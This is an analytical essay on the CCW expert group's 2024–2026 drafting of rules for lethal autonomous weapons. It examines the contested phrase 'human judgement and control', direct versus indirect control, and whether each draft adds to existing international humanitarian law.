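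South Korea called the phrase the "core problem" of Box II and compared it to the dispute over "lethal" in Box I. It supported the US wording, "control and human judgment", and offered "human judgment and control" as an alternative. The US wording is close to what the group had agreed in 2019 and 2023, which was probably part of its appeal. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes that the United States helped to draft the group's 2019 guiding principles and has cited them ever since.

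States also disagreed on substance. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States said the most important issue was whether users can rely on a weapon to choose and attack targets. On that view, a commander needs a weapon that works as expected, and continuing control matters only to the extent that it helps. The American argument in March that autonomy can save civilian lives follows from the same view, because if a machine identifies targets more accurately than a soldier, requiring the soldier to intervene could make an attack worse. But reliability does not remove the case for control, since a commander who can rely on a weapon to hit the tanks it was designed for may still need a way to stop it when the situation changes.

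China's delegate discussed Box II on 3 March without mentioning "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to South Korea, India's comments on the box resisted replacing the draft's various terms with "development and use" throughout. The United States and Australia also resisted this change. The wording affects human control because a rule that covers development would apply to engineers and procurement officials as well as commanders. Italy went furthest in that direction and wanted human control across the entire life cycle, including political direction before development begins.

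Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, reported that a majority in the room wanted to keep "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or something similar, while others wanted to delete it. In den Bosch kept the phrase in his May 2025 text but changed the order to "judgement and control". At his briefing in New York, he explained the qualifier "context-appropriate" by saying that most delegations thought the necessary level of human involvement depended heavily on context, but he did not explain the new order.

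The May word order matches the alternative South Korea had offered in March and is slightly looser than November's. In "human control and judgement", "human" clearly applies to control, whereas "human judgement and control" can be read as human judgement plus control of any kind. The change thus moved the text a little towards the American position, although Israel later said that it too had objected to this version.

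### Direct and indirect control

The argument over wording reflected a practical question, which in den Bosch put to the group on 3 March. He asked whether delegations agreed that human control need not mean direct, real-time oversight at every stage, and whether it could sometimes be more indirect, as with certain existing weapons. He acknowledged that delegations had such weapons in mind, including systems that their armed forces considered necessary and their lawyers considered lawful.

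The ICRC's delegate answered that control need not be direct or physical at all times, since a weapon controlled that way would no longer be autonomous. In the ICRC's view, the law requires control over the weapon's effects, which users achieve by ruling out weapons with uncontrollable effects and by restricting where and how they use the others. Switzerland agreed.

That answer does not set a minimum for human involvement. In his New York briefing, in den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has intervened. "Probably not," he said, "but where exactly do we draw the line?"

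Later in May he circulated a background paper on human judgement and control and on the critical functions of LAWS. In it he returned to two questions he had first asked in March. The first was whether control must be direct or whether indirect control, including control exercised before the weapon selects and engages a target, can suffice in some situations. The second was which features of the context should determine the appropriate level of control.

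Human Rights Watch (2025) replied on 28 May. It agreed that absolute human control is unnecessary, but complained that the paper had not made clear what "direct" and "indirect" meant. The paper implied that a kill switch, which lets an operator stop the weapon, is direct control, and that parameters set in advance are indirect. Human Rights Watch argued that neither is enough by itself:

- A kill switch is only useful if the operator has time to use it.
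- Parameters depend on their quality, as the paper itself acknowledged, and also on how long before the attack someone sets them.

The second point matters most for proportionality, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change quickly. A commander might reasonably decide at noon that destroying a vehicle is worth the risk to two people in the warehouse beside it. By one o'clock there may be thirty people in the warehouse, and the vehicle may have broken down and lost most of its military value. A limit on the area or the type of target would not account for either change. Human Rights Watch concluded that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before it.

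Taken strictly, this would rule out most LAWS, because their users often do not know when the weapon will strike. Singapore raised a related problem in 2026 with the example of air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. A more workable test would compare the time since a person last assessed the area with how quickly conditions there can change. An assessment of open sea may remain reliable for hours, while one of a market street might be out of date within minutes. The December text recommends limiting a weapon's duration but does not connect that limit to the last human assessment.

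Human Rights Watch also questioned the idea of adjusting control to context. It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions had often said the weapons would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but that states which acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. In its view, the level of human control should determine which contexts are acceptable, not the reverse. Redrafting the phrase would not fully answer this objection, which concerns what armies do with weapons they already own.

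Eleven European states, including France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, filed a joint paper on the "human element", according to the Reaching Critical Will list of documents. The title does not specify control, judgement or involvement. The signatories included Finland, which had preferred "involvement", and Italy, which wanted control throughout the life cycle. The United States focused on the machine in its paper, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In its 2024 submission, it had already argued that states should define LAWS by the function a machine performs, because criteria based on the machine's sophistication would become obsolete.

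At the September 2025 session, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Two months later, a large group of states noted "growing convergence" around the concept in a working paper for the convention's parties (CCW, 2025). Both descriptions can be right, since governments may agree to use a phrase partly because each can interpret it in its own way.

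### From a ban to a recommendation

The text's legal effect changed more than its wording. The July 2024 draft prohibited LAWS that operate without appropriate control or human judgement, and required states to ensure that the remaining weapons had both. The November draft still contained a prohibition and a positive obligation, which Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* noted with approval. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 has no such prohibition. It provides that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures.

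The first measure on the list, ahead of the limits on targets and duration, concerns judgement most directly. It recommends a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly in view of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It also recommends "due regard for ethical considerations". Box IV separately recommends human judgement and control across the weapon's life cycle, which the July text had required.

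In December, In den Bosch also moved the main statement about human judgement and control from Box II to Box III. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he explained that Box II deals with existing IHL obligations and Box III with obligations specific to LAWS. Australia had asked him in March to remove the phrase from Box II for a similar reason, but suggested moving it to Box IV.

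The date he dropped the ban is less certain. It must have been in one of his 2025 revisions of Box III, on 6 March, 12 May or 18 December, and December is the most likely. Human Rights Watch complained in its 28 May statement that the new draft did not ban anti-personnel systems, but did not mention a missing ban on systems without human control. In January 2026 it asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and said it cared more about the substance than about which term the text used. This evidence is indirect, because a short statement cannot cover every omission.

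The reason also has to be inferred. The ban overlapped with the prohibition on using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, so in den Bosch may have cut it while removing duplication from Box III. He was also trying to win over governments that opposed any new prohibitions, some of which had said in August 2024 that the text should only clarify how existing law applies. A separate ban on weapons without human control would have been hard for them to accept.

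The overlap is incomplete, though. An air-defence battery might switch itself on when its radar detects missiles over a closed stretch of sea. Its effects may be easy to anticipate and limit, so the December prohibition would allow it. Under the November ban, its owner would also have had to show enough human control and judgement, perhaps by pointing to the officers who installed the battery and set its limits months earlier. Whether that would suffice depends on how far in advance a person may exercise control. The strictness of the ban therefore depended on how the group answered in den Bosch's question about indirect control, and it had not agreed on an answer.

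A state that wants a strict rule can still find some support in the December text. LAWS "may only be used in accordance with IHL", and human judgement and control is "needed" to ensure this, so using a weapon without such judgement and control arguably breaks the rule. But "needed" does not clearly impose a duty on anyone. A government could treat it as a general observation and point out that the next paragraph, which does address states, uses "should".

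The 2026 drafts changed the phrase again. The August draft required "human judgement and control", as the ICRC (2026) noted. At the final session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed "control and human judgement", which was close to the July 2024 wording, and added a reference to people exercising control "directly or indirectly". Britain and Israel welcomed the new order. Canada, Greece and Panama preferred the old one but said they could accept the change, though Canada and Panama attached conditions.

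## Did each version add to existing law? What states said

Delegates often disagreed about whether a paragraph was new without settling what would count as new. A text can add to IHL by prohibiting something the law now allows, as a ban on every weapon without human control might do. It can also make a general rule specific. For example, IHL already requires feasible precautions in attack, and a maximum search time for each weapon would let an outsider check compliance with part of that duty. Some additions apply a duty earlier, so that a state breaks the rule by building or storing a weapon, before anyone fires it. Others extend a treaty rule to states that never joined the treaty.

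Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains most of the written rules on attacks. The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties to it, but many of its rules bind them anyway as customary law, which comes from consistent state practice that governments accept as legally required. The ban on attacking civilians is one of these rules, so repeating it creates no new obligation for any state. Repeating the duty of legal review might, because states disagree about whether that duty is customary.

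Whether a paragraph adds to existing law also depends heavily on the legal form of the final text, which the group's mandate left open. A paragraph that would change the law if adopted in a binding protocol would not change it if adopted in a report.

From the start, In den Bosch tried to keep existing law separate from new measures. Reaching Critical Will lists two background papers from May 2024, before the first version of the text. One covers the existing IHL applicable to LAWS, and the other covers measures needed for compliance and possible additional measures.

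### July 2024 and the appeal to agreed language

The clause requiring the effects of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable drew the clearest legal objections in August 2024. According to Varella, the United States argued that existing IHL does not require these properties and that they do not belong in a legal instrument. Russia argued that they are not legal categories.

Ireland took the opposite view on 4 March 2025, according to the UN transcript. Its delegate argued that IHL already requires users to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty, and that for LAWS this means including all four properties.

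Ireland's argument works for predictability, because a commander cannot weigh expected civilian harm without predicting it. It is much weaker for explainability, because no existing rule clearly requires an army to know why a missile's seeker selected one ship over another. The American objection on explainability was therefore probably right.

Although it wanted new law, the campaign group Article 36 thought that the first four prohibitions in the July text reflected existing law and were useful to restate as a basis for new rules. They covered weapons that nobody can use lawfully, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, attacks on civilians, and weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and control. Article 36 was mostly correct, except that the first prohibition applied to the weapons themselves and not just their use. The main candidates for new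 law were therefore the ban on LAWS without control or judgement, the predictability clause and the compulsory limits on operations.

Russia considered a structure of prohibitions and regulations premature, and did not think the text needed the word "prohibit" to achieve the aims of a prohibition. In den Bosch was still asking in March 2025 whether to write "it is prohibited" or "must not be used", the wording of the 2023 report.

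The states that wanted to keep to agreed language did so partly to avoid what the American delegate called "rehashing old debates". Pakistan replied that the group now had the benefit of hindsight and of the ICRC's comments. The group's mandate, as reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, offers some support for both positions. It required the group to work by "building upon" its earlier recommendations and conclusions, which can be read as a reason both to keep them and to add to them.

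Delegates also disagreed about what the agreed language said. In March 2025 Russia cited the group's 2019 guiding principles as requiring human control, while the United States denied that any agreed text mentioned it. The American account is closer to the wording. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction" and to a "responsible chain of human command and control". The second phrase concerns military command and does not clearly require control over each weapon.

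The Group of 16, a coalition that includes eleven Latin American states, wanted the text to go well beyond IHL and include elements of human rights law, the UN Charter, international criminal law, and rules on the arms trade and the environment. It also agreed with the ICRC that existing IHL does not answer every question these weapons raise. Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Portugal pressed again for some of these references to other bodies of law in March 2025. Russia answered that states had discussed the matter for over ten years without consensus. The list of general principles in the December text still names no body of law except IHL.

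### November 2024: how much was restatement?

When delegates debated the November text in March 2025, they largely agreed that the first four paragraphs of Box II were restatements. South Korea said they reaffirmed existing principles and norms, and Switzerland and Britain described them similarly. Türkiye traced the first three to earlier reports of the group and the fourth to the CCW's preamble.

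Germany saw "substantial added value" in reaffirming that IHL applies to LAWS. Sierra Leone welcomed the restatement but also wanted specific prohibitions and restrictions. China agreed in principle that IHL applies fully to LAWS, but said the weapons pose new challenges and asked the group to clarify how states should interpret and apply the law to them.

Restating a rule can also change it by accident. The fourth paragraph was based on the Martens clause, an old formula under which "the principles of humanity" and public conscience still protect people in cases no treaty covers. The November version referred to LAWS not covered by the CCW. Pakistan objected that this implied some LAWS fell outside the convention, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 March. The December text refers only to "cases", as the preamble does.

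Switzerland raised a broader concern that if the group rewrote some IHL rules specifically for LAWS, readers might doubt whether the others still applied. The United States similarly worried that if one rule were stated twice in different words, lawyers might infer that there were two rules. These are good reasons to keep restatements short and close to the original wording, but they are not reasons to avoid adding rules that are openly new.

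The fifth paragraph, on human control and judgement, was harder to classify. Australia said context-appropriate human control and judgement "is not an existing IHL norm". The United States went further, arguing that IHL does not require human control as such and that software may lawfully control a weapon. Israel said human-machine interaction is not a primary rule of IHL, though it could accept human involvement as a way to implement the law.

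Pakistan answered that the treaties do not mention human control because earlier weapons depended on human decisions at critical moments, and their drafters took those decisions for granted. The American delegate replied that autonomous technology already controls the identification, selection and engagement of targets in weapons that almost every country represented possesses. That is strong evidence against a duty of constant control. But several supporters of the phrase were assuming only that a person who understands a weapon decides when and where to use it, and the American reply does not refute that.

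Norway described the paragraph as a "small but logical step" from the group's conclusions on judgement in 2019 and control in 2023. The ICRC argued in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that control should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty, even if the treaty does not list "human control" as a requirement. The campaign Stop Killer Robots accepted that existing IHL does not explicitly refer to human control, and gave this as a reason to write it down. So there was little dispute about the written law, but delegations disagreed about what it implies and whether to make that explicit.

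### Whether IHL reaches development

The proposal to write "development and use" throughout the text raised the question of at what point a state can break the law. Brazil, Italy, Switzerland and the ICRC supported the proposal. Pakistan made the fullest case for it, distinguishing two parts of IHL: targeting law, which governs how armed forces use weapons in hostilities, and weapons law, which restricts weapons because of their nature and design. Pakistan argued that if biased training data lead a system to attack protected people, regulating the system's use cannot make it lawful later.

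The ICRC based its argument partly on the duty to respect and ensure respect for IHL, which also applies in peacetime. It also cited the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which bans the transfer of any mine whose use it prohibits. The United States rejected this broad reading of the duty to ensure respect. In its view, a state violates IHL by using a weapon unlawfully in armed conflict, not by omitting a safeguard during development, though it considered such safeguards important for implementing the law.

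Both sides cited Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which creates the duty of legal review. Pakistan said the article exists to prevent the development of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Israel read it more narrowly, saying that states must check during development whether future use would be lawful, but that the article does not tell them how to develop weapons. Israel's reading is closer to the article's wording, but Pakistan's fits its purpose better, since a review that came too late to stop a weapon would achieve little.

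ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) notes that the convention's parties reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to the development of these weapons. A government could accept this and still hold that the only duty during development is to conduct a review, so the dispute remains open. India endorsed the general statement that IHL applies to development and use, but wanted the prohibitions and regulations limited to use unless a treaty provides otherwise. A protocol on LAWS could be such a treaty, so India's account of existing law does not by itself rule out a new duty.

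### May 2025 and the 42 parties

At the end of the September session, Brazil spoke for 39 parties, and three observer states associated themselves with its statement. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 26 November the number of parties had risen to 42, about a third of the convention's membership. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, and Malawi was no longer listed. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) sets out their common position.

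The 42 parties said the text prohibited some LAWS, restricted the design and use of others, and contained elements needed to "uphold and strengthen compliance" with international law. They did not specify which elements they considered new law, so a government could have signed while believing that the text mostly explained existing duties. They also left open the possibility of improving the text.

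The 42 parties endorsed an earlier version of the text, which limits what their endorsement shows about the final 2025 draft. In den Bosch issued that draft in December, about three weeks after the paper. He left out the clause on predictability and traceability, and probably also the ban on LAWS that lack human control, both of which could have added to IHL.

### The December text beside existing rules

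In January 2026 Human Rights Watch partly disagreed with how in den Bosch had separated existing law in Box II from LAWS-specific obligations in Box III. It said that the first five paragraphs of Box III "largely reiterate" IHL and that the text needed more specific prohibitions. The comparison below mostly supports Human Rights Watch. The last column assumes that states put the wording into a binding protocol.

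| December 2025 text | Closest existing rule | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Box II: general application of IHL | Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, the CCW preamble and customary law | Nothing of substance |
| Box III, 1: weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Articles 35 and 51; customary law | Nothing of substance |
| Box III, 2: effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Article 51(4)(c); customary law on indiscriminate attacks | Possibly a more specific test, through "anticipated" |
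| Box III, 3: attacks on civilians | Articles 51 and 52; CCW protocols on mines and incendiary weapons | Nothing of substance |
| Box III, 4: making, storing and transferring unlawful LAWS | No equally broad rule; the amended mines protocol bans some transfers | An earlier duty |
| Box III, 5: use only in accordance with IHL | Articles 48, 51 and 57; customary law | Nothing of substance |
| Box III, 6–7: human judgement and control | No written rule on control; Article 57 requires precautions | More specific guidance, but mostly as recommendations |
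| Box IV, 1: legal review | Article 36 | A recommendation to states outside the protocol |
| Box V, 5: investigating incidents | Duties to suppress violations and investigate war crimes | A more specific duty to have effective mechanisms |

Some of the restatement came directly from the March debate. The United States had proposed merging two overlapping prohibitions by adding weapons "otherwise incapable" of lawful use to the paragraph on inherently indiscriminate weapons, and paragraph 1 now does this. Paragraph 5 is close to another American proposal, a sentence limiting LAWS to uses that respect distinction, proportionality and precautions.

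Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" from paragraph 2 and replace "controlled" with "limited", citing Article 51. In den Bosch made only the second change. Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to estimate civilian harm from the information available, and that unforeseen harm does not by itself make an attack illegal. This is correct, but the paragraph requires users to anticipate effects only "as required by IHL in the circumstances". Those words largely meet the objection, but also make it doubtful that "anticipated" adds much to existing law.

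Paragraph 4 is the clearest exception to Human Rights Watch's judgement. Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, but does not expressly forbid it to manufacture or stockpile one that it could not. Paragraph 4 would expressly forbid both. On the American view of IHL this is plainly an addition, but the ICRC could treat it as spelling out the duty to ensure respect for the law. The paragraph may affect few weapons, because it covers only those that cannot be used lawfully and exempts training and countermeasures.

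In the December text, the paragraphs that sound binding mostly repeat existing law. The more original paragraphs are mostly recommendations, including paragraph 7, which contains most of the detail specific to LAWS. Sweden asked in March 2025 to change "need to" to "should" in the corresponding paragraph of the November text, which indicates that the earlier wording was firmer.

The clause on legal reviews recommends something that parties to Additional Protocol I are already required to do. The opening words of Box IV, "in addition to their legal obligations", preserve that duty, but Human Rights Watch wanted them deleted so that the box's provisions would not carry less weight than the rest of the text. Acheson reports that a few participants in the January consultation wanted reviews, testing and training to be obligations. That meeting was for observers, so their comments do not show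 what the convention's parties thought of the December wording.

For states outside the protocol, the recommendation could be a small step forward. The United States said in March that it could accept a principle based on Article 36 if the wording suited non-parties. Pakistan noted that many such states already review new weapons as national policy, so even a binding version might change their legal obligations more than their practice.

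The December version dropped a possible addition to existing law from Box V. The July text required states to suppress violations of either "the agreed measures" or "international law", with both options in brackets, and In den Bosch chose international law. A state would therefore have no duty under that paragraph to act against an officer who ignored a recommended limit but stayed within existing law.

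### The draft articles and draft Protocol VI

In one of two earlier proposals, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States set out to clarify existing IHL. Article 7 provides that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The proposal had ten sponsors in 2024 and eleven in 2025, when Czechia joined, according to Reaching Critical Will's lists.

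The draft articles are more detailed than the rolling text in some respects. They allow a combatant to rely on autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence, which can depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. Unlike the December text, they also list factors a commander should consider when assessing proportionality, including the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon operates and how many military targets it could find there. For a munition searching farmland for armoured vehicles, this would mean estimating how many enemy vehicles and how many ambulances are nearby.

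The sponsors also applied rules to design, even though the United States held that IHL is mainly concerned with use. Under Article 1, for example, developers must not design systems to target civilians, and may develop only systems whose effects can be "anticipated and controlled" as the circumstances require. Article 7 let the sponsors present these measures as ways to comply with existing law. They evidently did not share Israel's concern that "anticipated" went beyond existing law.

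The Group of 16 instead proposed a legally binding sixth protocol to the CCW that would require meaningful human control. Sierra Leone, one of its sponsors, told the March 2025 session that the proposal and the rolling text had converged considerably, citing the application of IHL, human control, prohibitions on certain systems, weapons reviews, human responsibility and risk reduction. Sierra Leone still wanted the rolling text to refer explicitly to the possibility of a binding instrument.

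The two models therefore overlap in subject matter and differ most in legal effect. States' support for the rolling text as a basis for negotiations closely followed that division. All members of the Group of 16 except Argentina and the Philippines joined the November 2025 paper, while none of the eleven sponsors of the draft articles did. France and Germany, which had sponsored neither proposal, also joined.

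In den Bosch used material from both sides. The December provisions on interfaces, guidance and training in Box V repeat Article 6 of the draft articles almost word for word. The December text uses "must" for investigating incidents, where the draft articles use "should". The Group of 16 got an explicit reference to human control, but not the word "meaningful" or a binding duty to ensure that control. The ICRC later called the elements in the group's draft report a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument, but still asked for a ban on weapons that target people and for targets to be limited to military objectives by nature.
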